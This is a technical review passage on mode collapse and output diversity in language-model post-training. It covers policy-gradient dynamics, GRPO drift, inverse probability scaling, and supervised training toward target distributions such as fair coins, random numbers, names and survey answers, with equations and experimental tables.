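The right-hand side does not depend on $y$, so every good response has the same probability. The required change in reward can be small. If the reference model gives "heads" 60% and "tails" 40%, both have a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.05$, then the reward for "heads" stays at 1 and the reward for "tails" rises to 1.02. A 70/30 target would need a further bonus of 0.04 for "heads", which MARA does not include because its target is always equal probabilities.

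Like preference matching, MARA works on whole responses, so an outcome with more acceptable wordings comes up more often. Written reasoning creates a bigger problem. If the reward checks only the final answer and its format, the best policy makes a response with meaningless reasoning as likely as one with sensible reasoning. Xiao and colleagues' entropy term similarly led to unreadable text. In practice, MARA changes the rewards only of responses that the model samples, and training stops long before it could reach such a policy.

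The results on open-ended tasks were modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They generated ten answers to each test prompt, estimated how many were distinct, and scored quality with a reward model not used in training.

| Method | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 1.17 |
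| GRPO | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, a related method | 3.88 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 4.62 | 1.60 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the advantage of MARA with a reverse penalty could be due to chance. Every trained model was less varied than the original on a measure based on differences in meaning. In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more high-reward molecules than the standard method in the main comparison, but the standard method sometimes found more with other settings.

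In their experiment closest to a random draw, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose uniformly between 1 and 2. Either number, correctly formatted, earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several random seeds and penalty weights. With the ordinary reward, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one run. With MARA, many runs ended close to an even split and earned similar rewards.

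The ordinary runs became more lopsided than the objective requires. Since both numbers earned the same reward, the best policy keeps the starting model's odds between them, whatever the value of $\beta$. The starting model favoured 1, and most of the collapsed runs ended with only 1s, but the others ended with only 2s. No value of $\beta$ makes producing only 2s the best policy, so at least part of the collapse must have come from how training proceeded.

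## How policy-gradient updates widen small differences

GRPO and most other reinforcement learning methods for language models are *policy-gradient* methods. They sample responses from the current model and move its parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. How far an answer's logit moves depends on how often the model already gives that answer, so training can change the odds between two equally good answers long before it reaches an optimum.

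### The rate at which the odds change

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive this effect for a model that picks one outcome from a list. Outcome $i$ has a logit $z_i$, a probability $p_i$ and a fixed reward $r_i$, and the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k$. Raising $z_i$ raises $p_i$ and lowers every other probability:

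$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_i} = p_k\,(\mathbf 1\{k=i\} - p_i)$$

Multiplying by the rewards and adding up gives the gradient of the average reward:

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_k p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i$$

The quantity $a_i = r_i - \bar r$ is the outcome's *advantage*. Since $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$, training that follows this gradient changes the odds at the rate

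$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The factor $p_i$ appears because the model samples a common outcome more often, so training adjusts its logit more often.

Suppose a model asked to flip a coin answers "heads" 40 percent of the time, "tails" 20 percent, and gives an invalid reply 40 percent. Valid replies get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0. The average reward is 0.6, so heads and tails both have an advantage of 0.4. The log-ratio of heads to tails still grows at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$.

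### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is "inevitable" and that the ratio between two outcomes grows exponentially, even when their rewards are equal. The coin example shows why this is too strong. If $f$ is the share of invalid replies, a valid reply has an advantage of $1-(1-f) = f$, and the rate becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{heads}}}{p_{\text{tails}}} = f\,(p_{\text{heads}} - p_{\text{tails}})$$

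If every reply is valid, $f$ is 0 and the exact gradient is zero, however lopsided the model is. The same is true whenever all the outcomes earn the same reward. Exponential growth would require a constant rate, but training also removes the invalid replies that drive the growth. Solving the equations from the same starting point gives these shares:

| Invalid replies | Heads among valid replies |
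|---|---|
| 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. Among several correct answers, the one that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability, but the others decline as a power of training time. When there is only one kind of wrong answer, their share falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so halving it takes four times as much training. GRPO usually divides advantages by their standard deviation within the group, which speeds this up to $1/t$ but leaves the table unchanged. Wrong answers instead become more evenly distributed, because training lowers the most common one fastest. The paper's experiments measured accuracy on Python problems, so they did not test these predictions about variety.

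The effect also depends on how the size of a training step is measured. An ordinary gradient step is measured by the change in logits. A *natural-gradient* step is measured by the change in probabilities, and the rate becomes $a_i - a_j$, without the factors $p_i$ and $p_j$. Rad and colleagues point out that equally good answers then keep their relative probabilities. Both kinds of step maximise the same average reward, so that objective alone cannot cause the widening, contrary to what Sinha and colleagues claim.

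A real language model has no separate logit for each complete answer, so training on one response also changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues estimate this influence by comparing the gradients of two responses' log-probabilities. Rewarding one correct solution to a mathematics problem tended to raise the probability of other correct solutions that used the same method, but it had little effect on those that used a different method, or even lowered their probability. The equations for separate outcomes therefore only roughly describe how a language model's probabilities change.

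### Forces in the other direction

A KL penalty changes the objective, so the formula above needs an extra term. When every reply to the coin request is valid, a penalty with weight $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{heads}}}{p_{\text{tails}}} = -2\beta\, p_{\text{heads}}\,p_{\text{tails}}\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{heads}}}{p_{\text{tails}}} - \log\frac{q_{\text{heads}}}{q_{\text{tails}}}\right)$$

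where $q$ is the reference model's probability. The penalty pulls the odds back towards the reference model's odds. The product $p_{\text{heads}}\,p_{\text{tails}}$ also makes recovery slow once one answer has almost disappeared. It is 0.25 for an even split but about 0.01 when tails has a probability of 1 percent.

An entropy bonus instead pushes answers towards equal probabilities. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, show that under natural-gradient training, a bonus of weight $\varepsilon$ shrinks the log-ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$. But the bonus also keeps some probability on wrong answers. At the optimum, a wrong answer with reward 0 is $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ times as likely as a correct one with reward 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that ratio is 0.7 percent, so 1,000 possible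 wrong answers would together be more than three times as likely as two correct ones.

Penalties do not always prevent collapse. Huang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. With all five methods, accuracy on competition mathematics rose and later dropped abruptly. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of alternative solution strategies.

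### Drift from small groups

The equations so far describe the average update, but GRPO estimates each update from a small group of responses. The advantages within a group sum to zero, so the logit of an outcome that appears $n_i$ times in a group of $G$ moves in proportion to $n_i a_i/G$, where $a_i$ is the outcome's advantage. If a group contains an invalid reply and more heads than tails, the logit of heads therefore rises relative to that of tails.

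With the starting probabilities above, a group of eight contains 1.6 more heads than tails on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is 2.1. In about 16 percent of groups, tails appears more often and gains on heads. Early luck can therefore put the less likely answer ahead, and later updates widen its lead. This may be why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with the numbers 1 and 2 ended up producing only 2s, although the starting model favoured 1.

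Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a small population by chance. The typical fluctuation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach a similar conclusion for natural-gradient training, where GRPO's average update doesn't change the odds between correct answers. In their mathematical model, sampling noise still eventually concentrates the probability on a few of those answers.

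Whether drift continues once every answer is correct depends on whether the method subtracts the average reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple policy-gradient method that does not. Each update makes the sampled correct response more likely, so a model that simulates a fair coin and samples heads becomes slightly biased towards heads. With a learning rate of 0.2 and one flip per update, the probability of heads rises from 50 to 55 percent. The average change in the logits over all possible flips is zero, but the logarithm of the softmax's denominator is a convex function of the logits, so random changes raise its average. This lowers the average log-probability of the correct answers, and the paper proves that the expected KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution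 therefore never falls.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group whose rewards are all equal has zero advantages and produces no update (*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, 2025). *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as $\sum_v w_v^G$, where $w_v$ is the probability of drawing a response with reward $v$ and $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, this probability is 43 percent when 10 percent of replies are invalid and 92 percent when 1 percent are. Drift in GRPO therefore slows as invalid replies disappear, just as the average widening does.

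Wang and colleagues tested their method on a one-layer transformer that had to find paths through a graph of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100 percent accuracy on its training problems. After that, the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one path for each pair of endpoints. With a KL penalty, the model kept more paths but was less accurate on the training problems.

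### Entropy can hide the change

Researchers often track entropy during training to detect a loss of variety. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives its rate of change:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\log p(y),\ \frac{d}{dt}\log p(y)\right)$$

Entropy falls when training mainly raises the probability of responses that are already likely, and rises when it mainly raises the probability of unlikely ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested an approximation based on this kind of covariance across 44 intervals between checkpoints, from 11 training runs that had not failed. The approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of the intervals, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change.

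In the coin example, entropy starts at 1.05 and at first rises at a rate of 0.013, because training moves probability from the invalid reply to both heads and tails. It rises even as the odds between heads and tails become more uneven. Entropy later falls, reaching about 0.40 when 1 percent of replies are invalid. Rising entropy therefore does not prove that a model is keeping its valid answers balanced, so an evaluator would need to measure the spread among valid answers separately.

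### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, replaces each reward $r_i$ with $r_i/p_i$. Training treats the $p_i$ in the denominator as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The average scaled reward is then $R = \sum_k r_k$, and each logit moves at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - R\right) = r_i - p_i R$$

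This is zero when $p_i = r_i/R$, so at the stationary point each probability is proportional to its reward. In the coin example, $R = 2$. The logit for heads initially rises at a rate of 0.2 and the logit for tails at 0.6, so tails catches up, and the model approaches an even split with no invalid replies. Sinha and colleagues prove that the exact dynamics converge to the distribution $r_i/R$ if no reward is negative and at least one is positive. Apart from the factor $R$, the update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on examples drawn from that distribution.

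Adding 1 to every reward therefore changes the result under inverse probability scaling, although it has no effect on ordinary training without a penalty. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 become 2, 2 and 1, and the model would end up giving invalid replies 20 percent of the time.

*IPS-GRPO* divides each reward by $p_i$, which it estimates from the frequency of the outcome within each group. If a group of eight contains seven heads and one tails, each heads earns $8/7 \approx 1.14$ and the tails earns 8. To limit extreme values, the algorithm never divides by less than a threshold $\epsilon$. The rest of GRPO is unchanged. A group with no tails gives every heads the same reward and so produces no update, so the method cannot restore an answer the model has stopped sampling.

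### Experiments with IPS-GRPO

Sinha and colleagues first used a grid in which the model moves step by step and earns a reward that depends on where it stops. The target was to stop at each position in proportion to its reward. In two dimensions, with four equally good regions, GRPO mostly stopped in one region, while IPS-GRPO reached all four. IPS-GRPO reduced the reported distance from the target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, it reduced the distance much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. These distances are probably averages over grid positions, since a policy stuck in one of four equal regions would have summed differences of about 1.5.

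Another grid had two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. After training, GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the endpoint with 35 paths nearly every time, whereas picking evenly among all the paths would have reached it only 83 percent of the time. IPS-GRPO reached both endpoints at similar rates, although it used only a few of the paths to each.

The language-model experiment used Gemma-3 4B and HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers. The model had to propose cause-and-effect graphs, block structures or logical expressions that fit the observations. Every valid answer received a reward of 1. The score was the percentage of all valid answers that appeared among the model's samples. The comparison included FlowRL, a method designed to match a distribution defined by the reward.

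| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the score counts an answer if it appears at least once, so it does not measure whether the valid answers were equally frequent. The results also omit the model's score before training, so they do not show how much variety GRPO removed.

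The gain depended heavily on the settings. The 43.9 percent for causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and threshold. With groups of four, the score was 17.6 percent, barely better than GRPO. At a threshold of 0.2, it was 43.9 percent with groups of 16, 25.6 percent with groups of 32, and 42.2 percent with groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues explain that larger groups estimate frequencies better but can make the scaled rewards for rare outcomes very large.

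In the drug-design experiment, IPS-GRPO replaced the training algorithm in REINVENT, an established method for generating molecules. On a task that rewarded binding to a viral protein and ease of synthesis, the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580. When every synthesis step also had to belong to a particular class of reactions, the original REINVENT found about one molecule above 0.80, and the version with IPS-GRPO found 1,478.

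The experiment did not include a run with ordinary GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the frequency correction. If each molecule is its own outcome and a group contains no repeats, all the frequencies are equal and the correction leaves the relative rewards unchanged. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that frequency estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that the method does not directly apply to algorithms that use a second network to predict rewards, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the standard choice for RLHF.

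## Supervised training on a known target distribution

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples, so an answer's probability rarely recovers once it has fallen close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't depend on the model's own samples, so a developer who knows the target distribution can include every answer in the training data at the right frequency, even answers the model rarely gives.

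Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for outcome $i$ and $p^*_i$ the target probability. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\sum_i p^*_i \log p_i$$

If each outcome has its own logit, gradient descent moves that logit at the rate $p^*_i - p_i$.

Suppose a model answers "heads" 88 percent of the time. If the data treats "heads" as the one correct answer, its target probability is 1 and its logit rises at a rate of 0.12, then more and more slowly as the probability of heads approaches 1. If the target is a fair coin, the logit for heads falls at a rate of 0.38, the logit for tails rises at the same rate, and both stop changing when the two answers are equally likely. The logit for tails rises fastest when tails is very rare. If tails had a probability of 0.1 percent, its logit would rise at a rate of 0.499. In an ordinary policy gradient, the rate is multiplied by the answer's own probability,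 so it would be close to zero.

The developer can also train on single flips of a fair coin without writing down any probabilities. When the model's probability of heads is 88 percent, an example of heads raises the heads logit by 0.12 and an example of tails lowers it by 0.88, in units of the learning rate. On average, the logit again falls by 0.38. The updates are noisier, though, and individual examples still move the logits after the model reaches an even split.

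### Numbers, names and fruit

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, applied this loss to three chat models, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They listed a set $T$ of valid answers for each prompt and minimised the cross-entropy over complete answers:

$$L = -\sum_{y \in T} p^*(y)\log \pi(y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,\pi) + H(p^*)$$

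The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the same for every model, so minimising this loss also minimises the forward KL divergence from the target to the model. Each answer needs a stop token, because otherwise every "10" would also count as a "1" and the two numbers could never be equally likely.

The training used LoRA, which adds small matrices to a model and trains only those. The matrices amounted to less than 0.1 percent of each model's parameters, and training took at most 50 steps.

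When the original models were asked for a random number from 1 to 10, their answers had entropies between 1.07 and 1.88 over 1,000 answers. After training on that prompt, the entropies were between 2.28 and 2.30. Entropy is a good test here because only the uniform distribution reaches the maximum of 2.30.

First names were harder because the training data couldn't include all of them. Zhang and colleagues drew 200 names from US birth records for 2022 and trained the models to match that sample. Before training, the models produced 129 to 225 distinct names in 1,000 answers. Afterward they produced 442 to 490, compared with 714 in a sample from the records. Most of the trained models' answers were names outside the training sample. A model that fit the sample perfectly would never produce those names, so when the training list is incomplete, it can help to stop training before the loss reaches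 its minimum.

To test transfer, they trained on five of six tasks and tested on the sixth. The tasks were to generate first names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations. Llama 2's entropy on the held-out task rose from 1.19 to 2.73 for countries and from 2.33 to 3.28 for fruits. Training on the task itself raised entropy considerably further in both cases. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat models, changed little.

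In a larger test, Llama 2 wrote 1,000 short biographies of fictional people. The original model named 284 of the people Evelyn, made 966 of them women and gave 764 a birth year of 1985. After training on the six tasks, which included no biographies, the model used four times as many different first names and named only 11 people Evelyn. But 762 were still women and 211 were born in 1985.

Zhang and colleagues then trained another copy on 210 profiles that were roughly balanced by gender, birth year and birthplace. Of the 1,000 people this copy generated, 487 were women and 478 were men, and no birth year appeared more than 39 times. Careers remained uneven, with 140 architects. If a developer needs particular frequencies for an attribute, including it in the training targets is safer than relying on transfer.

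### Turning a distribution into next-token targets

Baldelli and colleagues trained models on mathematical distributions with many shapes. In each prompt, they named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one random number. They compared two ways of presenting the target, which they call soft and hard.

The soft method gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. For a partial answer $s$, the target probability of the next token $v$ is

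$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s}$$

Suppose the target is uniform from 1 to 10 and the tokeniser writes one digit at a time. Both 1 and 10 begin with the token "1", so it needs twice the probability of any other first digit:

| Answer so far | Next token | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
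| Nothing | "1" | 0.2 |
| Nothing | Each digit from 2 to 9 | 0.1 |
| "1" | Stop | 0.5 |
| "1" | "0" | 0.5 |
| "10", or a digit from 2 to 9 | Stop | 1 |

The probability of 10 is then $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.1$, as required. A model that gave all nine first digits the same probability would return 1 and 10 each 5.6 percent of the time, and every other number 11.1 percent of the time.

For each training example, the program draws an answer from the target distribution and follows its tokens through the tree. It computes the KL divergence from the target probabilities to the model's probabilities at each step and averages these values over the answer. An example that follows the answer 7 thus trains the model on the correct probabilities of all nine first digits. This average and the loss used by Zhang and colleagues are both lowest when the model's probabilities match the target at every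 branch of the tree.

The hard method is ordinary SFT on answers drawn from the target. An example with the answer 7 raises the probability of 7 but gives no information about the other digits, so the training program uses each prompt 32 times, each with a new draw. Thirty-two draws are far too few to show the shape of a distribution with thousands of possible values, so the model has to combine what it learns from different prompts.

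### How much the error falls

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. The training data contained 1,988 prompts covering 24 families of distributions. Another 12 families appeared only in testing, including a distribution with four bell-shaped peaks and a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities. Soft training took 189 steps and a median of 1.8 minutes on four GPUs, while hard training took 1,988 steps and a median of 18.3 minutes.

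The error measure is again the Wasserstein distance, here divided by the width of the target's middle 90 percent. The table shows the median error over the 12 unseen families, with 1,000 separate calls per prompt.

| Model | Original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.370 | 0.244 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
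| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.168 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Across all 12 models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The result for the original Llama model mostly reflects a few enormous numbers. GPT-OSS-20B once output about $10^{31}$ when the target was a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The tuned models were still far from perfect, since 1,000 true random draws from a bell curve would score about 0.01.

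The improvement carried over to prompts worded differently from those used in training. Baldelli and colleagues phrased the request as a question, added an irrelevant sentence, or wrote the parameters in a different format. In each case, every tuned model's next-token probabilities were still closer to the target than the original model's were with any wording.

They also retrained four models with soft targets for 2,016 steps, about as many as training with hard targets uses, and the two methods then had similar errors. Hard targets may therefore be more practical when a developer has samples but no list of probabilities. Soft targets matched the next-token probabilities about equally well after a tenth as many steps, but the experiment did not include a short run with hard targets.

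Changing the temperature of the original models did not work as well as fine-tuning. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, but it also makes invalid answers more likely, and at a temperature of 3 no model gave valid answers more than 30 percent of the time. Prompting the model to invent a random string and use it as a seed also worked less well than fine-tuning.

### From numbers to cities

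Training only on numbers also changed how models answered requests such as "Name a random city". Baldelli and colleagues tested 102 such requests with 100 calls each. The share of distinct answers rose in nine of the 12 models with both soft and hard targets, often by a factor of two or more.

The four cities that Gemma 3 27B originally named most often fell from 74 percent of its answers to 15 percent after soft training. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B originally answered "Wednesday" 80 percent of the time. After training, its most common day still made up about 40 percent of its answers, compared with 14 percent for a uniform choice. The models' answers to these requests became more varied but were still not well calibrated.

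The two Llama models gave less varied answers after training. In Llama 3.2 3B, soft training spread the probability over more first tokens, raising the number needed to cover 90 percent of it from 29 to 86, but the share of distinct answers fell from 36 to 19 percent.

Variety is also of little use if the answers are bad. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, groups ten answers to each prompt by meaning. Its utility score rewards quality only for the first answer in each group. The table compares the original models with versions trained on soft targets. The last column shows the percentage of 100 GSM8K school mathematics problems that each model solved.

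| Model | Distinct answers | NoveltyBench utility | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23% → 39% | 2.80 → 3.14 | 69% → 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% → 49% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 86% → 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% → 32% | 2.17 → 2.86 | 90% → 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% → 73% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 62% → 2% |

Utility rose in eight of the 12 models and fell in Qwen3-0.6B, both Llama models and GPT-OSS-20B. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-OSS-20B suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible" and a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer" after hard training. Both count as new answers, although neither car exists.

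### What the training costs

Arithmetic suffered most, with the estimated GSM8K score, averaged over the 12 models, falling from 0.65 to 0.53 with soft targets and 0.55 with hard targets. Some larger models lost nothing. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with written reasoning switched off, makes models answer too briefly on problems that need several steps. The near-total loss in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, would fit this explanation, but they did not test this explanation. Mixing examples of worked reasoning into the training data might help.

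The longer soft run brought Qwen3-1.7B's GSM8K score back to 69 percent. In GPT-OSS-20B, it restored most of the lost NoveltyBench utility, but the GSM8K score stayed at 3 percent. Open-ended answers were less varied after the longer run than after the short one. The median number of first tokens needed to cover 90 percent of Qwen3-14B's probability was 2 originally, 211 after the short run and 54 after the long one.

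After soft training, 11 of the 12 models predicted the next token in ordinary text at least as well as before, so the training did not simply flatten all of their probabilities.

Some models also had trouble with formatting after soft training. In one test, models had to write medical exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A to D. Before soft training, GPT-OSS-20B had a TV distance of 0.17 from uniform, and all its questions were usable. Afterward, the distance among usable questions fell to 0.06, but only 21 percent of the questions were usable. Counting the unusable ones as errors raises the distance to 0.79. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B produced no usable questions after soft training. Qwen3-14B's distance fell from 0.28 to 0.18, with no unusable questions.

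### The same loss with different data

Because the two losses have the same minimum, a comparison between the methods of Zhang and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues mainly tests their training data. Baldelli and colleagues trained four models on the older data, in which every target is uniform, and tested them on the 12 unseen families of mathematical distributions:

| Model | Original error | Zhang and colleagues' method | Baldelli and colleagues' soft method |
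|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.275 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.247 | 0.223 | 0.135 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.559 | 0.149 |

The older method used seven times as many training steps, so its larger errors are not due to too little training. Training only on uniform targets does not teach a model to give one answer more often than another on request.

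On the older tasks, such as fruits and occupations, neither method was clearly better. On categories that neither had trained on, the older method came closer to a uniform choice in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 12B, and the newer one came closer in Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The differences were small compared with the variation between categories. This is still a strong result for the newer method, because it had trained only on numbers, while the older one had trained on five related categories. However, models trained with the newer method gave more answers outside the lists of valid ones. Some were reasonable answers missing from the lists, and others were mistakes.

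### Models that are too varied

A model can also spread its answers too widely. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(P) = \sum_x P(x)^2$$

Their *collision ratio* divides the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too often, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, or *over-dispersed*. A fair coin has a collision probability of 0.5, and a 90/10 coin has 0.82. A model that returns 90 percent heads when asked for a fair coin has a ratio of 1.64, and one that returns heads and tails equally often when asked for a 90/10 coin has a ratio of 0.61.

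SFT on a small sample can cause either error. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model after training and $b$ the difference between its average distribution, over many repeats of the training, and the target $P$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(P) = \text{variance} + \sum_x b_x^2 + 2\sum_x P(x)\,b_x$$

The variance term is the sum of the variances of the model's probabilities across repeats. The first two terms can only increase repetition. For example, a model that copies the frequencies of ten fair coin flips has no bias on average, but its collision probability averages 0.55 rather than 0.5, because ten flips rarely split evenly. The last term can be positive or negative. If the target is a 90/10 coin and the model gives each side a probability of 0.5, this term is −0.64, which outweighs the squared bias of 0.32 and makes the model's outputs more varied than the target.

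Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

$$|C(\pi) - C(P)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)}$$

If a model's forward KL from the target is small enough, its samples must also repeat at close to the right rate. But a model's samples can repeat at the right rate without matching the target distribution. For example, a 70/30 coin and a 30/70 coin have the same collision probability (the chance that two independent samples match) and the same entropy.

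They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer to a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had medians between 0.99 and 1.10. Qwen3.5-2B's answers were therefore about as spread out as the human answers, but its median TV distance from them was still at least 0.32 on each survey because it chose some answers too often and others too rarely.

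Small training sets made Qwen3.5-2B worse, and on one survey its ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10 percent of the correct ratio on all three surveys. With the full training sets, their median TV distances from the human answers were between 0.06 and 0.11. Those human answers include the ones the models trained on, so the distances don't show how well the method would work on a new survey.

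The clearest cases of over-dispersion came from programming problems. For each problem, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of 32 generated programs with that of human-written Python programs that an automatic judge had accepted. They scored similarity from 0 to 1 instead of checking for exact matches, because two programs are rarely identical. Before fine-tuning, programs from two Gemma models were too similar, and those from two Qwen models were too varied. Training on the human programs moved all four models closer to the human level of variety. The comparison included any generated program that was valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from wrong solutions.

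### When ordinary SFT narrows the output

If SFT moves a model towards the spread of its training data, the same loss that restores variety when the replies follow the intended distribution will also remove variety when the data is narrow. Suppose a general instruction dataset contains 100 differently worded requests for a random city, each with one reply, and 60 of the replies are Tokyo. A model that fits this data well will answer "Tokyo" about 60 percent of the time, even if the base model's answers were more varied.

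*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in stories, with variety measured as the entropy of labels such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. In the paper's own SFT runs, the models that fitted the post-training data best wrote the least varied stories, and adding examples of the same kind reduced variety further. In the survey experiments, by contrast, more data helped because the examples had the same spread as the population the model was supposed to imitate.

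Larger models may lose more variety because they fit narrow data more closely. Springer and colleagues found that, among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. The instruction-tuned models were the developers' releases, whose post-training can include more than SFT.

Their remedy, *annotation-anchored training*, separates the choice of what to write about from the writing itself. If $z$ is a short description of the content, the intended distribution of responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

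$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $R$ is the distribution over content that the model learned in pretraining, and $Q$ is the way of responding that it learns in post-training. During pretraining, each document follows an annotation listing features such as its topic and the people in it. Each post-training example contains the prompt, an annotation and the response, but the loss covers only the response. The model therefore learns how to write a good story about a given subject without learning to prefer the subjects in the post-training data. When a user asks for a story, the model writes an annotation and then a story that fits it.

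In the best cases, this reduced the loss of variety to a sixth of that under ordinary SFT. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85 percent of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. Adding post-training examples also increased variety.

The method needs annotated documents during pretraining, so a developer cannot add it to a finished assistant through a short fine-tuning run. Ignoring the loss on annotations does not freeze the parameters that produce them, so training on the responses could still shift the choice of content. The target is the distribution the model learned from its pretraining text. This suits a request for a story, where nobody has specified the frequencies, but to simulate a 70/30 coin, the model still needs training examples that follow the stated odds.

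## Reinforcement learning that scores each draw against a known target

Supervised training on a known target needs example answers or their exact probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs neither, but it does need a program that extracts the outcome from whatever the model writes, and a reward for each response. Rewarding each response is difficult because a single coin flip is neither right nor wrong, and only a group of flips can be compared with the 50/50 target.

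### Why a score for the whole group fails

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so if every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. An obvious reward, the negative TV distance between the group and the target, has this problem. If ten flips of a fair coin give eight heads and two tails, the TV distance is 0.3. Every flip gets a reward of −0.3, the mean is also −0.3, and every advantage is zero. When Arabi and colleagues tried this reward for ten steps, the gradient was zero at every step.

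As a workaround, they also sampled 256 responses to a prompt, split them into four subgroups of 64, and set each response's advantage to its subgroup's score minus the mean of the four scores. The advantages are no longer zero, but in a subgroup that scores above the mean, the surplus heads get the same advantage as the scarce tails.

This reward also has the wrong optimum for some targets, because even a perfect sampler's 64 draws rarely match the target exactly. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 90 percent and 64 rare outcomes share the other 10 percent equally. A perfect sampler's draws have an average TV distance of 0.106 from the target, while the distance is only 0.100 for a model that always gives the common outcome, so that model gets a higher average reward.

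### A separate reward for each draw

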